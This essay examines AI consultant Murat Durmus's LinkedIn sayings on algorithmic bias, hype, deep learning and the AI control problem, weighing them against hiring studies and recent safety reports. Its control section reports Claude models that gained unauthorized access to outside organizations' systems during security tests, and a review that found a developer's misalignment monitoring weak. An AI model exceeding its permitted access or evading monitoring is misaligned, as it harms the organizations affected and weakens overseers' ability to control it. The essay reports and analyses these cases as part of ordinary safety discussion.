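# Murat Durmus's LinkedIn commentary and quotations on AI ethics and risk

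## Who Murat Durmus is, what he posts and who reads it

Murat Durmus is the founder and chief executive of AISOMA, an artificial intelligence (AI) consultancy in Frankfurt am Main, Germany. He writes short texts about AI for LinkedIn and has collected many of his sayings in self-published books. His recurring subjects are AI ethics, the responsibilities of companies that adopt AI, the risk that it will escape human control, and hype about its abilities and effects. He favors aphorisms, which are short, self-contained general claims, usually made without argument or evidence.

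According to his profile on Thinkers360, a directory in which consultants and speakers present their work, AISOMA was founded on July 4, 2017, and has a team of data scientists, visualization experts and software developers who build predictive models for clients and the data infrastructure to run them. Clutch, a directory of business service providers, lists the firm with two to nine employees, an hourly rate of $100 to $149, a minimum project size of $5,000 and no client reviews. Durmus therefore sells AI as well as commenting on it. The work presumably gives him a close view of how companies buy and use machine learning. It also gives him a reason to be visible, since the profile that lists his posts advertises him for consulting and for talks on AI, AI ethics and the future of work.

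His earliest public appearances had little to do with ethics. In 2017 and 2018 he presented AISOMA as a predictive analytics startup and talked with the head of the air-technology branch of VDMA, the German engineering association. In November 2019 the trade magazine *IT-Director* interviewed him about renting AI as a cloud service, which he praised while warning against depending too heavily on one supplier. The same month he explained to the news agency pressetext why a robot's insults can hurt. He said that if the sentence is well made, it matters little whether the listener knows a machine produced it. By then he had also begun to write about ethics. A blog entry from October 2019 offers slides on AI ethics and algorithmic bias (systematic error in a computer system's outputs that disadvantages some groups).

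### What he posts

Thinkers360 credits Durmus with 37 articles and blog posts, and those it displays date from October 2019 to July 2021. No other public list of his writing has as many dates. Apart from two entries imported from a WordPress blog, the entries do not name the platform, so the others may have appeared on LinkedIn, somewhere else, or both.

In a typical aphorism, dated October 21, 2020, Durmus writes that AI is highly interdisciplinary and concludes, "let's approach it in an interdisciplinary and holistic way." The entry contains nothing else except a tilde and his name at the end.

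Five days earlier he had posted a quote card, an image of a short quotation and its author's name, made for sharing on social media. He introduced it with the proverb that a picture says more than a thousand words. People are not all in the same boat, the card reads, "but we all live in the same Data Ocean." The line reverses a cliché to make the point that people's circumstances differ but the collection and use of data reaches everyone. It leaves out who collects the data and what anybody should do about it. The entry's tags are AI, business strategy and leadership.

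His reading lists are plainer and more directly useful. In his list of October 7, 2020, he names eleven software packages and frameworks for measuring or reducing unfairness in machine learning, including LinkedIn's own toolkit, and notes where the code is not available.

He also writes LinkedIn articles, which are longer than posts in the feed and have their own titles. Two of these carry no calendar date. *A Selection of Valuable Resources around AI* is a long reading list. *Beyond the Algorithm* reproduces the fourth chapter of an e-book that Durmus was selling for 99 cents, written in short numbered propositions in the style of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Thinkers360 lists another longer piece, "Do Companies need a Chief AI-Ethics Officer?", and dates it to February 22, 2020, but does not confirm that it ran on LinkedIn.

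Durmus alternated quickly between these formats. Thinkers360 lists seven entries by him between October 7 and October 25, 2020. Three are collections of tools or papers, and four are each built on a single saying or thesis. The subjects included fairness software, AI governance and the inefficiency of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. He also wrote about leadership in general, comparing a leader without vision to a candle without a wick.

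He often reuses material. The article on ethics officers appears again under April 4, 2021. Articles on the "6 Pillars" of an AI strategy and on combining AI with 5G networks and connected devices each appear in both December 2019 and May 2020. The date shown on the profile may therefore not be when a piece first appeared.

### From posts to books

*The AI Thought Book*, an e-book published on March 23, 2021, was his first collection of sayings about AI. It has chapters on AI itself, AI ethics, explainable AI (methods that try to make an AI system's results understandable to people), philosophy, business, work and society. It also includes three essays, a glossary and a short history of the field. Four months later he published a book of quotations from famous physicists.

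A few of Durmus's sayings can be traced from post to book. The October 2020 aphorism about interdisciplinary AI is among the nine quotations on Goodreads' page *The AI Thought Book Quotes*, with one change: Durmus now recommends a "Multidisciplinary & Holistic" approach. In November 2019 he wrote in German on his blog that AI is a transforming technology, not a revolutionary one. Three years later, almost the same sentence appeared in English as a bullet point in his second collection.

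That second collection is *Mindful AI: Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*. In its preface, signed in October 2022, Durmus says he had not thought of making a book out of the "outpourings of my neurons". Friends asked for one, and the reactions on social media "were so positive that they finally convinced me to publish it." This account fits the first collection better than the second, which came out nineteen months later and is subtitled "THE AI THOUGHT BOOK Reloaded". He may have been describing how the whole project began. He gives no figures for the response to his posts that led him to publish.

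*Mindful AI* keeps the earlier book's eight subject headings and three essays almost unchanged. The main visible addition is a part with eight articles. Two of these, on ethics officers and on employment and skills, share titles with pieces he had posted by early 2020. Another, on the criminal potential of AI, seems to have moved from book to post instead. It was an appendix to *The AI Thought Book* in March 2021, an online article that April, and then a chapter of *Mindful AI*.

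Durmus published the 246-page paperback *AI is much more than Technology* himself in March 2023. He had already used its title as the second line of the sales description for *Mindful AI*. Like *Mindful AI*, the book combines quotations, essays and articles. Judging by how often he repeats it, his comparison of AI to a tsunami is one of his best-known lines. It appears in both earlier collections and in the description of the 2023 book. According to the author's note, he has also published two technical guides with code samples, one on common mistakes in machine learning and one on 42 widely used algorithms.

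For readers without access to years of LinkedIn feeds, the collections are the easiest way to find out what Durmus has claimed, but they are weaker evidence of what he posted and when. The preface to *Mindful AI* establishes that his sayings circulated on social media before he gathered them, but not which ones, and he could have written or reworded some for print. A few can be firmly linked to LinkedIn. For example, *A Selection of Valuable Resources around AI* closes with a quotation in which he calls for more people with statistical skills from the human, social, life and environmental sciences, and he credits it to *The AI Thought Book*. That saying did appear on LinkedIn, though the copy is undated. Most of the others can be traced only to a book and its year of publication, so saying that Durmus posted them at a particular time would be a guess.

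### Who reads it

Web searches turn up no follower count for Durmus's LinkedIn account and no reaction total for any single post. LinkedIn shows these numbers to its users, but without them it is unclear whether he writes for hundreds of people or hundreds of thousands. Copies of his two LinkedIn articles each show three comments and no reaction count. Judging by their job descriptions, the commenters include a specialist in EU digital policy and a street artist who is a partner in a gallery. The six comments are mostly thanks and praise, and are far too few to describe his audience.

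Thinkers360 gives Durmus 223 points, including 110 for his work as an author and 61 for influence. These scores, which the site calculates with its own algorithm, rank him within the directory and do not measure readership. The "Journal Publications" heading on his profile covers interviews and articles in the German trade and general press, not research papers.

The other available numbers come from Goodreads, a site where readers catalogue and rate books. *The AI Thought Book* has six ratings there, averaging 4.17 out of 5, and no written reviews. According to a copy of the page for *Mindful AI* (2022) stored in September 2025, 26 people had marked the book as one they wanted to read, and Durmus had 58 listed books and five followers. By May 2026, according to a stored page for *Critical Thinking is Your Superpower* (2024), a guide to reasoning in a world of AI, he had 66 listed books and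 still had five followers. That book had two ratings about seventeen months after publication, one of four stars and one of two.

His books have drawn almost no discussion on Goodreads, a site where readers go to discuss books, but these figures don't measure his LinkedIn audience. Someone who sees a quote card in the feed pays nothing, needs no Goodreads account, and may never learn that a book exists. Even people who buy an inexpensive e-book often do not rate it. The count of 66 books measures how much he publishes, and having so many titles probably spreads any book readers he has thinly among them. He could have five Goodreads followers with either a very large or a very small following on LinkedIn.

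Some of his sentences also appear outside LinkedIn. Two of the 27 quotations on Goodreads' *Ai Ethics Quotes* page are his. One includes a tilde, his name and the title of *The AI Thought Book* in the quotation text, as his own posts do, so someone may have pasted it from LinkedIn. Any Goodreads member can add a quotation, so being listed there suggests that his words circulate but doesn't show that they are popular.

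In the spring of 2021, within three months of the publication of *The AI Thought Book*, podcasters and other interviewers were inviting Durmus to talk about AI in general and its regulation. In 2019 the trade press had asked him about cloud services. Thinkers360 lists a conversation on *The Ravit Show* on May 20 about the book, the future of AI and its regulation. Patricia Gautrin's French-language interview with him, about the myths and fears that surround AI, followed on June 8. On June 17 he appeared on the Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law's podcast series, in an episode called "Artificial Intelligence: Beyond the Hype". The listings give no audience figures.

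The dated entries stop in July 2021, and web searches find no dated LinkedIn posts by him from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether his subjects there have changed in those years. His books allow a rough comparison up to the end of 2024. Around 2020 he wrote a lot about data strategy, 5G and how companies should adopt machine learning, as well as ethics. *Beyond the Algorithm* and *Critical Thinking is Your Superpower*, which came out in December 2024, are about what AI does to human thinking and how people can keep thinking independently.

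Even that looks more like a change of emphasis than a new interest. In January 2020, among the posts on business strategy, he published a short piece on why one should not always use Google. He wrote that he had gone to his bookshelf to look up "synchronicity" in an encyclopedia and reached the entry, on page 340, two hours later, after reading a hundred others.

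## The warning about "racist" algorithms and the call for ethics in companies

In one of the harshest sayings in *The AI Thought Book*, Durmus tells readers not to be scared of racist people but of "'racist' algorithms because they have no conscience" and are much more effective. He is claiming that algorithms can discriminate by race, that they do so on a larger scale than people, and that they are therefore more dangerous. Research supports the first claim and partly supports the second. Whether the third is true depends on the system and on who checks it, and several recent studies found less bias in software than earlier studies had found in people.

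By putting "racist" in quotation marks, Durmus avoids a dispute over whether algorithms can be racist. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote in 2020 that they cannot, because machine-learning algorithms are mathematical formulas that know nothing about race. *Technology of Outrage* (2024) combines this with Domingos's view that people are algorithms too, and derives the absurd conclusion that people cannot be biased either. Durmus's wording concedes that software has no racist motives but leaves open that its results can still harm one group more than another.

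### Are algorithms worse than people?

The largest body of evidence on algorithms in use comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses four years of records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants by how they play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under US guidelines, a selection process has "adverse impact" on a group if the group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics's algorithms showed no adverse impact against Black applicants, recommending 52.5% of them and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But the guidelines apply the test to each job separately, and about 11% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants.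 Those positions drew 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

The games contain no overt information about race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model it builds. This kind of discrimination can occur even if no programmer is racist. The finding is limited, however, because only 40% of applicants reported their race, and a gap in selection rates does not by itself show that the software rejected better-qualified people.

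Durmus presumably means by "much more effective" that an algorithm can discriminate faster and more often than a person. Without software, people would have to screen the same applications, possibly with more bias, so volume alone does not make the algorithm worse. The distinctive risk is that many employers make the same mistake about the same person. Bommasani and colleagues found that, of the people who applied for ten pymetrics positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. In an earlier experiment with 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms, rejections followed the pattern expected if each employer decided independently.

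*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives a reason not to overstate this concern. It accepts that a single shared algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than many different algorithms are to all be biased against it. But a market with many algorithms can exclude the group in other ways, so sharing one algorithm does not necessarily leave more of the group's members without work.

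People also spread an algorithm's bias by following its advice. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations. Participants had four minutes per round to choose three of five candidates. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. For high-status jobs, participants who saw no recommendations chose mostly White candidates 49% of the time. The figure rose to 90% when simulated AI advice recommended only White candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates. When the advice had a milder bias, modeled on real systems, participants' choices matched it almost exactly. Even people who rated the advice as poor often followed it.

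These were paid online participants, and their choices had no consequences for real applicants. Professional recruiters in Denmark behaved differently. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined 58,765 vacancies at the country's largest job portal. They compared how likely women and men in its database were to end up on a recruiter's contact list, with 1.0 meaning parity. Recruiters who searched alone scored 0.81. Contacting the software's top candidates automatically would have scored 0.70, which fits Durmus's warning. Recruiters who looked at the software's list and then searched for themselves came closest to parity, at 0.85. Because recruiters chose when to consult the list, differences between the vacancies may explain some of the gap.

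Tests of language models fit the warning less well. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of résumés that were identical except for names typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced résumés with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often, a larger gap than the 1.6 points in the earlier experiment with human employers. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favor of Black-sounding names. The models answered only yes or no, outside any real hiring process. In medicine, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tested 24 model configurations on 50 cases written by clinicians and did not find the racial and sex disparities known from human pain assessment.

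Some recent tests are reassuring, but Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, found that some systems discriminated significantly in a simulation, especially against Black men. The danger therefore varies by product and year, while Durmus treats it as a fixed property of algorithms. He wrote the saying before today's language models, but pymetrics was already in use.

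Durmus is more balanced in *Mindful AI*. He writes that biased people and biased algorithms are both "already wreaking havoc", and that society is replacing "one evil with another". He adds that algorithms have the advantage of not taking correction personally or feeling offended.

The two remarks are compatible as descriptions, because a thing without a mind has neither a conscience nor an ego, but they imply different advice. If algorithms are easier to correct than people, a biased algorithm may be a lesser evil than a biased person once somebody has found the bias. The résumé results give this more hopeful view some support. Within three years, OpenAI's models went from favoring White-sounding names to slightly favoring Black-sounding ones and then to no measurable gap. Gao and colleagues think the likely cause is changes in training after the initial learning phase, though they did not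 test this. But lacking an ego does not make software correct itself. Someone has to examine it, and its owner, who can take criticism personally, may refuse access.

The missing conscience may also matter for a reason Durmus does not give. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* argues that people get less angry about discrimination by machines because they think machines lack prejudiced motives. If so, biased software could stay in use longer than a biased manager would keep the job. This is a better argument for the warning than the one in the saying.

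### Diverse teams

Durmus's most concrete remedy is to make the teams that build software more diverse. He calls this the easiest way to reduce bias and also "one of the most effective". In *Mindful AI* he adds that varied data sets are not enough and that teams must become more diverse as well.

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested much of this in *Biased Programmers?* (2020) with about 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them in a university training program. Each engineer wrote an algorithm to predict people's mathematics scores from biographical details like those in a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people. The researchers randomly gave some engineers realistic but skewed training data and others representative data. Two more groups received the skewed data with a reminder about bias, and one of these also got a plain-language guide to correcting it.

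Biased data caused most of the biased predictions. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers who scored low on a test of unconscious bias wrote less biased code. Diversity still helped, because engineers from the same demographic group, especially of the same gender, tended to make similar errors. Averaging the predictions of a man and a woman therefore improved accuracy more than averaging those of two men.

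This is evidence against the "one of the most effective" claim, at least if diversity means hiring different people and expecting each of them to write fairer code. But the engineers worked alone, so the experiment could not detect whether a diverse team might notice in discussion that a data set leaves people out. Later experiments on the question are hard to find. In *Ethical Machines Quotes*, a Goodreads page of extracts from a guide to AI ethics, Blackman cites a Columbia University paper, probably this one, for the view that diverse teams are desirable but "not necessarily the most effective" remedy. Blackman puts more weight on knowing the ethical and legal risks of training and testing a model.

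It is also doubtful that building a diverse team is the "easiest" approach. Only about 5% of the engineers in the experiment were Black or Latino, and Cowgill and colleagues say their group was slightly more diverse than US software engineers as a whole. A company that wants a diverse team has to recruit from that workforce. Downloading one of the fairness tools that Durmus listed in October 2020 is easier, though the user still has to choose better data. Written advice is not a simple substitute either, because although engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, most did not follow it.

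### Ethics officers and philosophy graduates

Durmus's article "Do Companies need a Chief AI-Ethics Officer?" dates from February 2020 or earlier. In its first summary on Thinkers360, he writes that discussion of AI ethics still takes place mostly in universities but that many companies are taking the subject seriously. He predicts that graduates of philosophy and ethics "will be in high demand" to examine AI-related processes "through a human lens". He repeated the remark about universities and companies in July 2021 to introduce a list of free ethics courses.

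The World Economic Forum's *5 ways companies can adopt ethical AI* (2020) had already recommended the job a month before Durmus's article. Its author had first taken such a post in 2014, at an AI start-up. In September 2021, *Why you should hire a chief AI ethics officer* (Minevich and Rossi, 2021) described the role as "on the rise" at leading companies. It called for candidates who knew technical AI, social science and business strategy, a combination harder to find than a philosophy degree. *The Chief AI Ethics Officer* (Sweidan, 2021) asked whether the new officers were champions of ethics or a publicity stunt.

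WorkLife (2023) reported that the job site ZipRecruiter had counted more than 12,000 listings for AI ethics roles in 2021, just over 11,000 in 2022, and only 1,139 in 2023 by June. Even allowing for the missing half-year, this was a steep fall, which ZipRecruiter's chief economist linked to the wider downturn in technology hiring. In 2024 the person appointed in 2014 wrote in The Innovator's *The Case For Appointing A Chief AI Ethics Officer* that "far too few organizations have done the same."

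More recent reports support the forecast more strongly, but they contain few numbers. The Manila Times (2026) says large organizations have begun to create permanent posts, such as head of responsible AI, tied to risk management and compliance. This work may suit lawyers and auditors at least as well as philosophers. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* names Amanda Askell at Anthropic and Iason Gabriel and Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind, and mentions six-figure salaries. It also reports suspicions that companies are "ethics-washing", or using ethicists to improve their image.

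Durmus was right that AI companies would want philosophers. But a few prominent appointments do not establish high demand for graduates in general, and neither report gives the number who have found such work. The most visible jobs also differ from the one he described, because they involve shaping how AI models behave more than examining how an ordinary company uses them.

His question about the ethics officer leaves out how much power the officer has. That may matter most, because a company could appoint an officer with too little authority to change anything. Computer Weekly quotes one specialist who wants the officer to report to the chief executive, the board or its risk committee, and to have the authority to pause any model that endangers fairness or safety.

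### Guidelines, regulation and explanations

Durmus repeatedly says that ethics has fallen behind technology. "We need to close this gap as soon as possible," he writes in the description of *Mindful AI*. He also says that "You can't do AI-Ethics without Ethics." In the book, he calls for "clear and uniform ethical guidelines" that people put into practice, and he calls for legal regulation in the title of a three-page article, "Why we need to Regulate the use of AI Technologies".

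These sayings express general aims but give companies and legislators no specific steps to follow. They include no test, deadline or penalty, and no mention of which body should enforce the rules. The nearest thing to a concrete standard is in the glossary of *Mindful AI*, which has about three pages on the European ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI.

The details he leaves out can decide whether a system counts as fair. The pymetrics software passes the four-fifths test across all jobs combined but fails it for about one job in nine when each is tested separately. A guideline that only forbids discrimination would not settle which calculation to use. Lending poses a harder problem. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, found that a seemingly neutral algorithm can still produce racial and gender disparities in loan prices. A model that used race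 and gender could narrow these disparities, but US law forbids lenders to base decisions on either. Anyone writing "clear and uniform" guidelines would have to choose between equal treatment and more equal results, and Durmus does not say which he prefers.

Lawmakers have since been more specific than Durmus was. As Gao and colleagues note, New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and requires assessment and monitoring. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes screening software, must face claims under existing discrimination law that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, call for more impact assessments and for rules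 that cover unintentional as well as intentional harm. Covering unintentional harm matters for Durmus's example because a court cannot find intent in an algorithm without a conscience.

He is more precise about explainable AI. "Explainability is one thing," Durmus writes, and "interpreting it rightly (for the good of society)" is another. The distinction is sound, because a rejected applicant might learn from an explanation that the software gave weight to cautious play in a game but still not know whether caution matters for the job. Wilson and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, report that explanations sometimes make people less likely to follow bad AI advice, but that this often depends on the kind of explanation. Durmus doesn't say who should do the interpreting. A developer looking for a fault and an applicant preparing a complaint need different things from the same explanation,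 and neither can work out how to read it from the phrase "the good of society".

In another saying, Durmus writes that recognizing a connection between two data points is not enough, and that the system "must ask why one point affects another." This is a bigger task than explaining how a system reached a result. A lender could learn exactly how its model used a postal code to set an interest rate and still not know why people in that area repay less often.

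## AI as a "tsunami", hype and the control problem

In his best-known line about the size of the change, Durmus rejects the idea that AI is just another technological wave and calls it "much more like a Tsunami that threatens to flood us" if people are not mindful. Yet in the opening chapter of *Mindful AI*, he calls AI "not a revolutionary but a transforming technology." These descriptions seem to conflict, because a tsunami arrives within hours and can leave little standing, while a transformation may take decades and starts from what is already there.

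The two descriptions are compatible if "tsunami" refers to how far AI reaches and "transforming" to what it does. AI would affect everyone, but by changing existing jobs and institutions rather than destroying them. The German blog entry of November 2019 suggests how he came to hold both views. Directly after the sentence about transformation, Durmus concedes that AI's reputation as a cure-all is far ahead of the technology. He seems to have aimed that remark at people who expected too much of AI, and the tsunami comparison at people who were not paying attention. But treating the tsunami only as a matter of reach leaves out its suddenness, which is much of what makes the image frightening.

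Neither saying includes a date or a quantity, so readers have to choose their own test for each. The tsunami comparison would look wrong if twenty years of widespread AI use changed work and politics no more than spreadsheets did. The "not revolutionary" claim would look wrong if there were an abrupt change within a few years, for example because AI systems took over AI research and sped up their own improvement.

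Recent evidence fits the second saying less well. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled. The same newsletter gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, that could soon exist if they run on cheap models. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examines the automation of research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, though the risk of catastrophe from them was low. These findings do not yet amount to a revolution, but calling AI "not revolutionary" was easier to defend in 2019 than it is now.

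The tsunami image is also weak because nobody makes a tsunami, whereas companies choose to build AI and consultants such as Durmus help other companies install it. Landymore reports in *Anthropic CEO Warns of "Tsunami" on Horizon* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the same image in February 2026. Amodei said that models were close to human-level intelligence and that society did not recognize what was coming. His version has the same weakness, and he runs one of the companies building AI, but it includes a claim about timing that events can prove wrong.

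### Remarks against hype

*Mindful AI* opens its first chapter with a joke about how many people would prefer AI to stay mysterious: "I have done a terrible thing. I have demystified Artificial Intelligence." The book does explain some of the subject, with an article on how machine learning works and a glossary of seventeen terms. But on the page after the joke, Durmus calls AI "an accelerator of evolution" and "a branch of philosophy and not of computer science", which doesn't make the technology less mysterious.

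In another saying, Durmus writes that AI fires the imagination of many people, "Unfortunately, also that of the foolish." He does not say which ideas are foolish, so someone who expects AI to cure every disease and someone who expects it to kill everyone can both share the line, each taking it to be about the other. He also blames the audience and leaves out the people who profit from exaggeration, whether by selling AI or by attracting attention on social media.

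Durmus has made sweeping claims of his own. In February 2020, according to Thinkers360, he wrote that companies with no plans to use big data analytics and machine learning "will no longer be able to maintain their market position". The forecast allows no exceptions, so a single bakery that keeps its customers without machine learning would disprove it. It is reasonable if read more loosely, as advice to large firms with a lot of data. But if AI hype means claims about AI's abilities or effects that go beyond the evidence, the forecast was hype, and Durmus had a commercial interest in it because he sells AI services.

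### Is deep learning inefficient?

His most easily checked criticism of the technology is a post from October 23, 2020, "Deep Learning is inefficient!" The entry adds only that the method is like using a "sledgehammer to crack a nut". Whether he was right depends on what he meant by "inefficient", which could refer to the computing power, energy and data that go into a system, or to the resources it needs to produce each result.

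"Sledgehammer" was a fair description of deep learning's use of computing power, and researchers were making the same complaint. Three months earlier, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) had found that progress in five areas of application relied strongly on increases in computing power. It warned that continuing this way was rapidly becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable. In a research brief with the same title, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) explain that deep learning needs so much computing power partly because its models can have more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, than training examples. The leading image-recognition system of the time had 480 million parameters for 1.2 million examples, or 400 per example.

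The cost per result, by contrast, has fallen. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes a study by the research group Epoch AI, which tracked over time the cheapest model that could reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of reaching the same score fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

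The fall is steepest, at 66% per quarter, when a level of performance is new, and slows to 32% two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. They also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

Other methods give very different figures. Earlier estimates of the decline cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to as much as 1,000-fold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers for model quality and found that prices fell by about half in a year. The price to the buyer per completed task stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use more tokens, the small units of text that providers charge for. Zhu's declines are probably so much smaller than Epoch's because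 Epoch follows the cheapest model that is good enough, while many customers pay for a better one.

For a fixed task and a buyer who shops around, then, deep learning has become far more efficient since 2020. In *Mindful AI*, Durmus later makes the complaint more cautiously, writing that "many AI systems are still inefficient" and need a lot of energy, but he concludes that "We need different, more efficient approaches." The gain counts against that conclusion, because the models in Epoch's comparison all use deep learning and so the more efficient approaches were not very different.

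The price figures cover the cost of running a finished model but not of training it, and a company can lower its prices by accepting losses, so they do not show that deep learning now needs little energy or data. Total spending has risen steeply. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If Durmus was worried about the technology's total use of resources, his complaint is stronger now than when he made it.

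His proverb, though, is about using a tool out of proportion to the job. A company that uses a large language model to sort invoices when a simple rule would do is still cracking a nut with a sledgehammer, even if the model costs almost nothing.

### The control problem

The AI control problem is how to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, under human control and acting as intended. Durmus devotes a short passage to it in *Mindful AI*, whose preface he signed the month before the release of ChatGPT. He considers the problem "still underestimated" and thinks it gets too little attention. He writes that people should allow AI "to interfere fully in our lives" only after finding a "satisfactory solution", and adds that there is still a long way to go.

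This is more demanding than his calls for guidelines and regulation because it sets a precondition. To apply it, somebody would have to decide what counts as a satisfactory solution, which is difficult because a method that controls one model may fail on a more capable successor. The solution would have to work for systems that nobody has built yet, or someone would have to reassess it for each generation. Somebody would also need the power to keep AI out of parts of life in the meantime, including in countries that disagreed. Durmus doesn't say who he means by "we".

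"Fully" is the vaguest word in the passage. Durmus does not say where the limit lies between slight interference, such as a chatbot that helps with homework, and extensive interference, such as software that runs a power grid without human approval.

His condition would let companies keep building more capable models but restrict what the rest of society hands over to those models. Limited uses could continue. This makes the condition easier to accept than a halt to research, and it leaves researchers with capable systems on which to test methods of control.

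A rule about how far AI may enter people's lives would also miss some of the danger, because models can do damage before any customer has them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that, for several kinds of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend), catastrophic harm is less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. Nor would such a rule have prevented the four cases described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

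### The condition in 2026

Whether the world has already broken Durmus's condition depends on the meaning of "fully". Many people now use AI almost every day, and companies let agents carry out long tasks, but people still make or approve many important decisions. It is easier to judge whether anyone has found a satisfactory solution, because METR has reviewed one leading company's case that its models are safe enough.

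In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low", up from "very low", as the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

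Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Even so, the finding supports Durmus's main point. If a model is safe mostly because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, nobody has solved the control problem for it, though that has not mattered much yet. This kind of safety also weakens as models improve. METR had already relied partly on limited capabilities when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of two weaker models in 2025. A month after the October review, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. That difficulty weakens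 any assurance based on limited capabilities.

### Learning through use

The best argument against waiting is that people learn to control a technology by using it. Before an AI system is released, nobody can list every way it might fail. If companies introduce systems gradually, the early failures happen while the systems are still weak, and engineers can apply what they learn to the next generation. Under Durmus's condition, society might wait for a solution that researchers can find only after the systems are released.

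Anthropic relies on this kind of experience in its risk report, where it claims that its record with earlier models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in newer ones. Its response to the four security incidents shows how it can learn from experience. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further incidents as severe.

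Amodei also makes an argument about competition in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He describes a "race to the top", in which a company raises the standard for the industry by showing that it can build AI responsibly. He says this works far better when the company is at the frontier. A careful company that waited for a full solution would lose that influence.

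These arguments are strong against a ban on all use, but Durmus does not propose one. His condition permits tests and limited uses, and Anthropic learned from the four incidents through tests. Gradual learning also depends on each generation of models resembling the last. Anthropic's report acknowledges as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, experience with weaker models could give false confidence about a stronger one, and the first serious failure might not be small.

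The safety of gradual use also depends on whether a company is willing to stop when a step goes badly. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading developer to invest too little in safety, because falling behind would do them too much harm. Benton was about to join METR and so has a stake in outside scrutiny, but a dispute over Anthropic's safety policy illustrates the problem. In a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objects that the policy's third version drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

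Durmus's demand is most useful here, because a condition set in advance is harder to drop under pressure than a promise to be careful. To work, the demand would have to replace "fully" and "satisfactory" with a specific step and a specific kind of evidence. One version might bar a company from letting AI agents run a power grid without human approval until an outside evaluator, whose report the company cannot veto, finds that the safeguards would hold even if the model tried to get around them.

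## The LinkedIn article on human consciousness, and the case for and against aphorisms

After the warnings about control, Durmus's LinkedIn article *Beyond the Algorithm* is surprisingly cheerful. It describes a future in which people still use AI but have become more curious, patient and independent in their thinking. Durmus calls this "The Renaissance of Human Consciousness". By "consciousness" he means roughly independence of mind. The article doesn't discuss whether machines could have experiences, which *Mindful AI* covers in two pages.

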